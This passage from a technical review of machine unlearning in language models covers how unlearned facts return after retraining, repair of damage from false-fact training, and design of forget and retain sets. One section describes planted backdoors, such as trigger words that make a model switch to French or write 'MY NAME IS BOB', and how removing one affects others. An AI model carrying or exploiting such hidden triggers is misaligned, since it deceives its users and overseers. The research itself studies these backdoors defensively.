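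$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method tested, as long as the unlearning had done little harm to other knowledge. One of the three methods trained the model on false statements, using every wrong option for each question, and is the closest to the corruption in *RESTOR*. Training on true facts about some events largely reversed its effect on other events, although it had initially lowered accuracy less than the other methods.

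This result would fit relation-level damage, since all the events share the relation "year". But Deeb and Roger also found that retraining on exam questions from four groups of broad subjects brought back answers in a fifth group, which shared no particular relation with the other four. So the change that hid the answers seems to have been broader than any one relation.

Facts learned in fine-tuning were harder to recover. The researchers taught the model random birth years for invented people, then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% both for gradient ascent with a retain set and for training on false answers. A model that had never learned the birth years reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so almost none of the unlearned facts had returned. Experiments with invented people may therefore exaggerate how permanently false training removes facts learned in pretraining.

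They also made the model hide some people's birthdays. They first taught it all the birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then trained only the upper half to unlearn some of them. Accuracy fell to 35% on the targeted birthdays and was 82% on the rest. Retraining on some of the targeted birthdays raised accuracy on the other targeted ones to 83%. So even damage to selected people's facts can be partly shared among them, and retraining on some of those facts can reverse the shared part.

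### The same relation or the same wording?

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, come closer to comparing entities with relations. They used a model trained on question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors and made it forget everything about ten of them. They then tried to bring back those ten authors' full names by retraining the model either on other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces, or on the full names of different authors.

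In the audit, retraining restored forgotten author names much better when the new facts shared a relation with the forgotten ones than when they shared an entity. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on other facts about the forgotten authors restored none of their names, even though the retraining texts contained names such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A few updates on the names of different authors restored some of the forgotten names.

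Yoon and colleagues attribute this to wording. The questions about names all followed nearly the same pattern, and the unlearning had suppressed the standard phrasing of the answers more than the names. Retraining on that phrasing made the answers accessible again. When they reworded the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, retraining no longer restored the names after 50 unlearning steps, although the retraining data still concerned the same relation.

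That suggests wording matters more than relation, as did the reworded questions in Dang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. But the evidence is inconclusive, because the varied questions also made unlearning faster and may have suppressed the names more thoroughly. A better test would retrain the model on other authors' names using differently worded questions. If the forgotten names still returned, the shared relation would matter independently of the wording.

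Retraining can also mislead, because it may teach the model the facts it is supposed to recover. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model. A comparison with a model that never knew the facts helps detect this. Siddiqui et al. (2025) made that comparison in *From Dormant to Deleted*. Retraining restored accuracy on the forget set after many unlearning methods, whereas a model trained from scratch without that set stayed at 50%.

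### Removing one backdoor and losing others

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested directly whether removing one piece of bad training also removes others. They used six models with up to eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. One backdoor made the model continue in French, another made it continue in capital letters, and another made it write "MY NAME IS BOB".

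To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary text that contained the trigger without the hidden behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the two backdoors that controlled capital letters. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors working, so ordinary further training was not the cause.

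Bouger and colleagues then measured how far each removal shifted the activity of each part of the network on text containing a given trigger. They compared this profile of shifts with the one produced by removing that trigger's own backdoor. The more similar the two profiles were, the less often the untargeted backdoor still worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. The profiles don't include the direction of the shifts, so similar profiles do not prove that two removals made the same change.

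This is good evidence that a repair can fix damage it did not target. But false facts may be more like the backdoors that usually survived. Removing other kinds of backdoor rarely stopped the model from writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or its counterpart for Alice. A false fact also links a particular prompt to a particular output, whereas writing in French is a general behaviour. The similarity of the triggers may also explain the successful transfers, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model could learn to ignore any sequence of three odd words. Their training also showed the model what to do instead, which the forget losses in *RESTOR* do not.

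### Unlearning half of the false facts

The missing experiment is to corrupt a model with false facts about many people, unlearn the passages about only half of them, and test the other half. To distinguish effects on particular relations from global effects, the tested people should be split into two groups. One group's passages would falsify the same relations as the unlearned passages, such as occupation and citizenship, and the other group's would falsify different ones, such as birthplace and language. The table gives the expected results on each group's falsified relations.

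| What the unlearning reverses | Treated people | Untreated people, same relations | Untreated people, different relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes specific to facts or entities | Recover | Stay damaged | Stay damaged |
| Changes shared within a relation | Recover | Recover | Stay damaged |
| Changes shared by all the facts | Recover | Recover | Recover |

The questions should use several wordings, so that a repair limited to one phrasing is not mistaken for a repair of the relation. The researchers should also score contradicted facts separately from uncontradicted ones, because the false statements about the untreated people would still be in the model. As a control, they could have the model unlearn passages of similar length about something else. If its knowledge about the untreated people recovered just as well, the recovery would not depend on unlearning the false facts about the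 treated people.

A simpler version needs only the model from the original leakage test, in which false facts about 25 people lowered accuracy on 25 others by almost 15 points. Rezaei and colleagues measured that leakage before unlearning but not afterwards. Applying NPO to the false passages and testing both groups again would show whether accuracy also recovers for the people those passages never mentioned. This test could not distinguish relation-level damage from global damage.

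## Designing targeted unlearning when damage may be shared

Unlearning can be used to repair damage from false passages or to delete information about one person. A repair should reach all the damage, including damage to facts about people the passages never mention. A deletion should stop the model from answering questions about the person who requested it, without changing its answers about anyone else. If a model handles everyone's occupation in a shared way, unlearning a false occupation for Mandela might also correct the model's answer about Marie Curie's, but deleting Mandela's true occupation could damage that answer.

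Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, estimate how one unlearning step affects facts outside the forget set. Gradient ascent changes the weights from θ to θ + ηg_F, where g_F is the gradient of the loss on the forget set F and η is the size of the step. The loss on any other set of questions D then changes by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(D)\approx\eta\,\langle g_F,\,g_D\rangle .$$

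In deletion, F contains true facts about one person, and D could be the occupations of other people. The product should be close to zero, because a positive value means that unlearning makes the correct answers about those people less likely. In repair, F contains the false passages, and D contains the true answers about people those passages don't mention. Here the product should be negative, so that unlearning makes the true answers more likely. An ordinary training step on the false passages goes in the opposite direction, so a negative product also means that such a step makes those answers less likely. For a small step, leakage and the spread of a repair are therefore the same effect with opposite signs.

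Kim and colleagues apply the formula only to deletion, so applying it to repair is an inference. The formula also describes a single step and doesn't predict the result of a full run. But it can be calculated for each group of audit questions before changing the model.

### Diagnose the level of damage

Suppose a company discovers that it trained its model on passages that state false occupations and citizenships for 500 people. It has since trained the model on other material and wants to keep that training, so it would rather not restore an older copy. It audits the model using birthplaces and languages as the uncorrupted relations, and compares it with a copy trained on truthful passages instead. The table gives three possible results, all invented, as drops in percentage points.

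| Result | Targeted people, corrupted relations | Untargeted people, corrupted relations | Targeted people, uncorrupted relations | Untargeted people, uncorrupted relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly entity-level | 20 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Mostly relation-level | 20 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Mostly global | 20 | 16 | 17 | 15 |

The first column is the same in every row, so the company could not work out which repair it needs by testing only the false facts. In the second row, the model has lost 200 correct answers about the 500 people's occupations and citizenships (500 × 2 × 0.20). If it also answers questions about 50,000 other people, it has lost 15,000 correct answers about them.

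The audit needs many questions. With accuracies near 60%, the difference between two models tested on n questions has a standard error of roughly √(2 × 0.24/n). That is 2.2 points for the 1,000 facts in the first column, but it would be almost 10 points if the passages had named only 25 people. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 4,800 questions. It is feasible to ask that many about untargeted people, and even a small drop in accuracy there affects many answers.

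### Choose what to unlearn

A forget set can consist of documents, everything about an entity, or statements of a particular relation. If the company knows which documents caused the damage, they are the natural starting point for repair. It then has to decide whether to unlearn the whole documents or only their false statements.

Rezaei and colleagues also tried unlearning only the k = 0 passages, which leave out the unrelated true facts. The table gives accuracy after unlearning for models corrupted at k = 4. Before unlearning, Llama-3 8B scored 45.72% and Mistral 7B scored 35.03%.

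| Model | Method | Full passages | False facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Gradient ascent | 35.29% | 47.51% |
| Llama-3 8B | KL | 41.95% | 57.67% |
| Llama-3 8B | NPO | 63.41% | 60.48% |
| Mistral 7B | Gradient ascent | 22.96% | 28.58% |
| Mistral 7B | KL | 36.04% | 44.92% |
| Mistral 7B | NPO | 42.47% | 43.55% |

With the shorter passages, KL recovered almost 60% of the lost accuracy in both models. In Mistral, it did slightly better than NPO. In Llama, NPO did 2.93 points worse with the shorter passages. Chance could explain a difference of that size, but NPO did worse with them at all five values of k, by 2 points on average. Whether to remove unrelated text therefore depends on the unlearning method.

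Someone has to find the false statements before a model can unlearn them. Rezaei and colleagues already knew which facts were false, and they used separately written passages instead of cutting sentences from the originals. They suggest that a language model could check documents against trusted sources, but they did not test this. The trained model would keep any false facts the checker missed and unlearn any true facts the checker flagged.

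It also matters whether the model ever learned the facts in the forget set. Kim and colleagues took 20 invented authors and divided 15 facts about each into three equal groups. The model had learned two of the groups and had never seen the third. In one run, they used gradient ascent to unlearn one learned group. In another, they also applied it to the unseen group. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer after 60 steps.

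| Facts tested | Before | Learned facts unlearned | Never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned facts in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Other learned facts about the same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the first run, the facts left out of the forget set lost 0.37, while facts about other authors lost 0.34. Unlearning some facts about a person did very little specific damage to the other facts about them, so a deletion request has to cover everything the model knows about that person. Adding the never-learned facts hardly improved the forgetting and did much more damage to facts about other authors.

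Unlearning only the falsehoods the model now repeats makes sense if the damage is at the fact level. If the audit shows relation-level or global damage, the safer choice is to keep all the false passages in the forget set. The model in *RESTOR* lost many correct answers while apparently learning few of the false ones, so passages whose claims it never adopted may have caused part of the shared damage. These passages also differ from Kim and colleagues' never-learned facts, which had not appeared in training at all. This recommendation is an inference, and the company could check it by trying both forget sets and comparing the results on untargeted people.

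### Decide how much belongs to a deleted person

When the goal is to delete knowledge from a model, the documents it came from are often unknown. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, used the model to generate the forget set, prompting it for triples and explanatory sentences about a person, and then unlearned both. They tested the method by unlearning 30 real people, one at a time, using only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

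Plain gradient ascent on Wikipedia text removed all the tested facts about the target from Mistral-7B, but the model then got only 12.4% of the facts about other people right. The same kind of update on the self-generated forget set also removed all the target's facts, but the model kept 84.0% of the others. The procedure has no retain set, so the improvement came from the forget set and how the researchers used it.

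Prompting the model with a list of relations increased the share of its knowledge about the target that the generated triples covered from 38% to 88%. Accuracy on other people's facts rose again, to 89.1%. Covering more of the target's relations therefore did not do more damage to the model's knowledge of other people, at least on average. We might have expected more damage if unlearning one person's occupation always damaged the model's knowledge of occupations in general.

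Removing every fact about a person may still not be enough, because a model can infer some facts from others. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley. A model that no longer recalls that they are siblings can work it out from their having the same parents. The researchers' method, DUMIC, looks for such chains of facts and keeps those that the model knows and that really support the target. It then solves

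$$C^*=\arg\min_{C}\sum_{t\in C}u(t),$$

where C must contain at least one fact from every chain and u(t) is the model's confidence in fact t. The method unlearns C together with the target, so it prefers to sacrifice facts the model is less sure of.

Suppose the model's confidence that Arthur is Ron's father is 0.9, and that he is Ginny's father is 0.6. For Molly as their mother, the values are 0.8 for Ron and 0.7 for Ginny (all invented). Of the available choices, unlearning both facts about Ginny's parents removes the least total confidence, 1.3. A request to forget one fact about Ron and Ginny would then remove two facts about Ginny and her parents. Wang and colleagues report that this method produces deeper forgetting than unlearning the target alone, and less loss of other abilities than unlearning every supporting fact. But the total includes only the facts the method chooses to remove,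 not accidental damage to what the model knows about other families' parents.

Repair might also require finding the other false claims that imply the one being unlearned. If false passages say that someone attended an American school and played for an American team, the model may still infer American citizenship after unlearning the false citizenship. None of these studies tests whether this happens.

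Selecting by relation would mean unlearning every false statement about occupations, no matter whom it concerns. This suits a repair when the damage is at the relation level. It would be wrong for deleting one person's information, because the model should retain everyone else's occupation.

### Choose what to protect

Rezaei and colleagues took their retain set from C4, a large collection of general web text. They argue that the retain set matters less in their test than in deletion benchmarks. But they scored the methods only on the 50 people, so damage to the model's knowledge of anyone else would not have lowered a method's score.

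A company repairing a real model has no reason to withhold correct information, so its retain set should include true facts that use the corrupted relations but concern people the false passages don't mention. During deletion, these facts protect the model's knowledge of other people from the update. During repair, they might also help restore the relation, since Dang and colleagues found that ending training with known facts about some people recovered accuracy about others. But that experiment involved new facts, and none of the work covered here has tested this method as a repair after training on false ones.

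The answers in the retain set should occur about as often as they do in reality. Otherwise, training on them could shift the answer distribution for everyone. This is an inference from the theory of common shifts.

Peleg and colleagues come closest to testing a more varied retain set. Their training set, SUITE, contains 25 facts about each topic to be forgotten, with both direct and reversed questions. The retain set includes other facts about the same entity, questions of the same form about unrelated subjects, other uses of the same words, and general knowledge. For example, one question of the same form as those about the Challenger disaster is how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres.

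The researchers compared SUITE with a narrower training set that had only direct forget questions and retain questions on related topics. The table gives results for the Challenger disaster in a small Llama model, which answered 51.1% of the retain questions correctly before unlearning. A fact targeted for forgetting counts as revealed if at least one wording of the question elicits it. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, RMU redirects the model's internal activations, and JensUn++ is the researchers' own method.

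| Method | Retained, narrower set | Retained, SUITE | Revealed, narrower set | Revealed, SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 23.8% | 45.2% | 16% | 4% |
| NPO | 40.8% | 39.8% | 96% | 12% |
| RMU | 46.9% | 49.8% | 100% | 100% |
| JensUn++ | 47.1% | 50.5% | 4% | 0% |

With better training data, GradDiff lost about a tenth of its retain accuracy instead of more than half. Peleg and colleagues write that both forgetting and retention improved significantly for every method except RMU, but NPO's retain score fell by a point. They made all the additions at once, so we can't tell how much the questions of the same form contributed.

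Even with SUITE, accuracy fell most on the facts closest to the target. Unlearning four topics in turn lowered accuracy on other facts about the same entities from 44.0% to 38.7% with JensUn++ and to 17.3% with GradDiff. On the most distant topics, which were absent from the training data, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 54.6% with JensUn++ and to 47.0% with GradDiff. Anyone deleting part of what a model knows about a person should therefore include other facts about that person in the retain set.

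### Choose the update

A refusal is an acceptable result for deletion but not for repair. JensUn++ trains the model to reply that it cannot verify the information. After unlearning all four topics this way, the Llama model revealed 3% of the target facts and produced no gibberish. With GradDiff, it revealed 38% and produced gibberish on 84.1% of the forget questions. But a repaired model should give Mandela's real occupation, and a refusal would only replace a wrong answer with no answer. If the model started refusing across the relation, it would also stop giving correct answers about other people.

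The same problem affects the retain loss. JensUn++ protects a retain example by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_r=\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where JS measures how far apart two probability distributions are and θ₀ is the model before unlearning. Half of the total weight w_t goes to the first token, since a wrong start usually leads to a wrong answer. Peleg and colleagues found that, with the narrower training set, methods that matched the earlier model's outputs damaged other knowledge less than methods that trained on the retain answers.

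In repair, however, θ₀ is the corrupted model. If it outputs that Curie was a musician, this loss will preserve the mistake. This follows from the formula, but how much it matters in practice is unknown. A company with relation-level damage should therefore train on verified answers for the corrupted relations, or match the outputs of an uncorrupted copy.

Which tokens the forget loss covers may also matter. Yamashita and colleagues apply part of their loss only to the words after the person's name, which state the attribute. A repair could similarly apply the forget loss only to the false object, such as "musician". This would avoid a side effect of unlearning that Yoon and colleagues identified, the suppression of ordinary phrasing. But it could leave behind damage caused by the rest of the passage, so the repair would need to be tested on people it didn't target.

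Some methods remove only what is specific to a name. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called PerMU. It adds noise to the name in a question to hide whom the question is about, then subtracts the model's normal probabilities from those it gives with the noise. Training the model towards this difference lowers the probability of answers that depended on the name.

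Suppose, using invented numbers, that a corrupted model gives "musician" a probability of 0.60 for Mandela. If the damage is specific to him, the noisy version might give 0.05, a difference of −0.55. If the model now predicts "musician" for everyone, the noisy version might give 0.50, a difference of −0.10, and PerMU would do little about the shared error. This is a reason to avoid PerMU for relation-level damage and to consider it for deletion, although the researchers did not test it on such corrupted models.

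Two other candidates target shared changes more directly. Palit and colleagues restored many old facts by removing the main direction of change from each weight matrix. The company needs the weights from before the corruption to calculate that change. With those weights, it could also go back to the old model, so the method is useful only when the later training added something worth keeping.

Self-distillation, which Kaplan and colleagues used to prevent forgetting, would make sense as a precaution when training on unchecked text. Using it for repair requires an uncorrupted teacher, because a corrupted one would pass on its errors. Neither method has yet repaired damage from false facts in any experiment described here.

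### Test beyond the forget set

An unlearning method can seem to work because the test uses the same kind of question as the training. After RMU training on Peleg and colleagues' narrower set, the model revealed 4% of the target facts when asked direct questions, but 100% when the test included reversed and indirect ones. For NPO, the figures were 16% and 96%. Repair needs similar variety, because a true fact should come back under every wording that worked in the clean model.

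Benchmarks also differ in what they treat as the boundary of the target. UGBench, which Wang and colleagues introduced together with PerMU, compares 13 methods on two models. Its "subject replacement" test replaces a name with an alias of the same person, such as "Charles Philip Arthur George" for Prince Charles. Other tests reverse the relation or ask for a fact that depends on the deleted one, such as the birthday of Prince Charles's son. All of these tests check whether forgetting goes far enough. The retain questions come from the same collections and probably include some shared relations, but the overall utility score does not separate those questions from the rest.

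*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tests whether a model that has to forget one fact about an entity keeps other facts about the same entity, excluding relations related to the deleted one. If the model has to forget a prize that Einstein won, for example, it could be tested on his place of birth but not on where he received the award. This corresponds to the audit's column for targeted entities and uncorrupted relations. The benchmark doesn't test whether the model still knows the prizes won by other physicists.

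Dahal and colleagues' method, NEDS, combines NPO with training on ten neighbouring facts. On Mistral-7B, NEDS scored 1.000 for forgetting direct questions and 0.839 for retained facts, compared with 0.992 and 0.717 for NPO. On Llama-3-8B, NEDS again scored 1.000 for forgetting but only 0.698 for retained facts, while NPO scored 0.938 for retained facts but only 0.635 for forgetting.

These retention scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and they are hard to interpret. On Mistral, the score was 0.653 before unlearning, and plain gradient ascent raised it to 0.834 without teaching the model any true facts. The score must therefore partly reflect something other than knowledge, perhaps the style or length of the answers.

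| Work | What the model should forget | Does it test other entities with the same relation? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, UGBench | A fact under rewordings, aliases, reversals and simple inferences | Not separately | PerMU improves forgetting by up to 50.13% and its generalisation by up to 43.53% |
| Yamashita and colleagues, Concept Unlearning | Everything about an entity | Partly: it tests other people's attributes, averaged over relations | Mistral-7B keeps 84.0% of them, against 12.4% with gradient ascent |
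| Dahal and colleagues, GONE | One fact, including inferences | No: the retained facts are about the same entity | NEDS scores 1.000 for forgetting and 0.839 for retention on Mistral-7B |
| Wang and colleagues, DUMIC | A fact and enough supporting facts to prevent its inference | Not part of its criterion for success | Deeper forgetting than from removing the target alone; the search takes 80.2 seconds per target |
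| Peleg and colleagues, SUITE | 25 facts about a topic | Roughly: it tests the same question form on unrelated subjects | After four topics, JensUn++ reveals 3% of targets and lowers retain accuracy from 53.2% to 51.6% |

Yamashita and colleagues come closest to testing whether unlearning damage spreads by relation, because their questions come from Wikidata triples and already have relation labels. Sorting their results by whether each question's relation appears in the forget set would show whether making a model forget one person's occupation damages its knowledge of other people's occupations more than its knowledge of their birthplaces.

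Testing a repair also requires people whom the company has not used to train or adjust the method. *RESTOR* used the same 50 people for choosing settings and for the final test. When damage may be shared, three separate groups of untargeted people would be better: one for the retain set, one for choosing settings and one for the final audit.

### How the audit result changes the repair

The company can now choose a plan for each of the three results.

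| Choice | Mostly entity-level | Mostly relation-level | Mostly global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | False passages about the 500 people | All false passages about occupation and citizenship | All false passages, as a first attempt |
| Retain set | True facts about the 500, plus some about others | True occupations and citizenships of many other people | Broad factual questions and ordinary text |
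| Update | NPO, or direct correction of each person's facts | NPO, then training on true facts if the relation stays damaged | NPO, then general retraining or a return to an older copy |
| Most important test | Other facts about the 500 | The same relations for people in neither set | Unrelated facts and general abilities |

If the damage is entity-level, the company can list all 500 people whose facts it has to repair. Ten correct facts for each person would be only 5,000 facts, so the company may not need unlearning to spread. It should still include some facts about other people to avoid causing new damage.

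With relation-level damage, the company cannot list every affected person. It should first unlearn only the false passages, using ordinary text as the retain set, and then repeat the audit. Suppose the drops change from 20, 15, 2 and 1 to 4, 13, 1 and 1. The model has mostly recovered on the 500 people, but the relation-level part has fallen only from 14 points to 12. The company should then add true occupations and citizenships for other people and test whether the model also improves on people outside that set. If it had added these facts at the start, it could not have told which step caused the improvement.

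If the damage is global, the company has little reason to concentrate on occupations. It can still try unlearning the false passages, because a shared change might be reversible. If unrelated facts don't recover, it has to compare the cost of broader retraining with the cost of restoring an older copy and repeating the later training.

Only a small part of these plans has been tested on models corrupted by false facts. *RESTOR* supports using NPO rather than gradient ascent, and removing unrelated text when using KL. Results from Kim, Yamashita, Peleg and their colleagues support choosing forget and retain sets carefully, but only for deletion. Three parts of the plans are inferences: choosing the repair according to the level of damage, using facts with the same relation to repair knowledge about untargeted people, and applying the loss only to false objects.

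If one of the 500 people later asks the company to delete their true occupation and citizenship, the company can use the same audit. Accuracy should now drop sharply on those two facts and stay unchanged everywhere else. If, for example, accuracy falls by 6 points on other people's occupations and citizenships but by 1 point on their birthplaces and languages, the deletion has damaged the relations, and the company should add more people's occupations and citizenships to the retain set. If accuracy falls by 6 points on all four relations, the damage is global, and the company should instead try a smaller update or a broader retain set.
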